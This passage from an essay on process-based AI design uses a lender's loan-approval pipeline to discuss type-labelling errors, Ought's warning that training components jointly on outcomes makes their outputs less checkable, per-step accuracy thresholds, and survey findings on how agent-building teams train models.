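Checking each step won't catch every problem, though. Suppose the credit committee meant the 20% debt threshold to apply to income before tax, but the model reads take-home pay from the payslip. The model reads every payslip correctly and the software applies the table correctly, yet the lender refuses people it meant to approve.

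Leahy and Alfour admire type systems, which can catch some mistakes of this kind before a program runs. A programmer could label one figure "before tax" and the other "after tax", and comparing them would then produce an error. This works only if somebody thinks to add the labels, so the lender should also test the whole procedure on complete applications for which staff have agreed on the right decision.

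### The pressure to train on results

A readable procedure may become less readable if its parts are trained together. Ought warned that joint training tends to improve the overall result but make the parts' outputs less meaningful. Suppose an engineer finds that tuning the payslip reader to reduce defaults would save the lender £120,000 a year. Staff would lose an "income" figure they can check against payslips, but the lender's accounts would show only the saving.

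Ought describes training on results as an attractor, a state that systems tend to drift towards. It hopes process-based design could become one too. Part of the system would check every proposed change and reject any that left a component without a clear role of its own, even if overall results improved. Ought admits that this would protect only individual systems and assumes a fairly sharp line between components that have a clear role and those that don't.

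The lender can set such a threshold for some steps. It could require the payslip reader to match the staff's answers on at least 99% of the 500 test payslips, regardless of how a change to the reader affects defaults. It would struggle to do this for a model that judges whether a business plan is realistic, because staff would often disagree about the right answer.

Businesses that use agents don't seem to be under much of this pressure yet. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 14 used models without any further training, and only one used models trained on results through reinforcement learning. Three teams planned to use reinforcement learning. Teams said further training took a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it when a new model came out. They seem to avoid it mainly because of that work, so this may change if training becomes easier.

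If the lender also uses the 600 trees for its hard cases, it may be able to recover some of the £120,000 by improving the trees. They are already trained on defaults, and the numbers inside them don't have to match a payslip.
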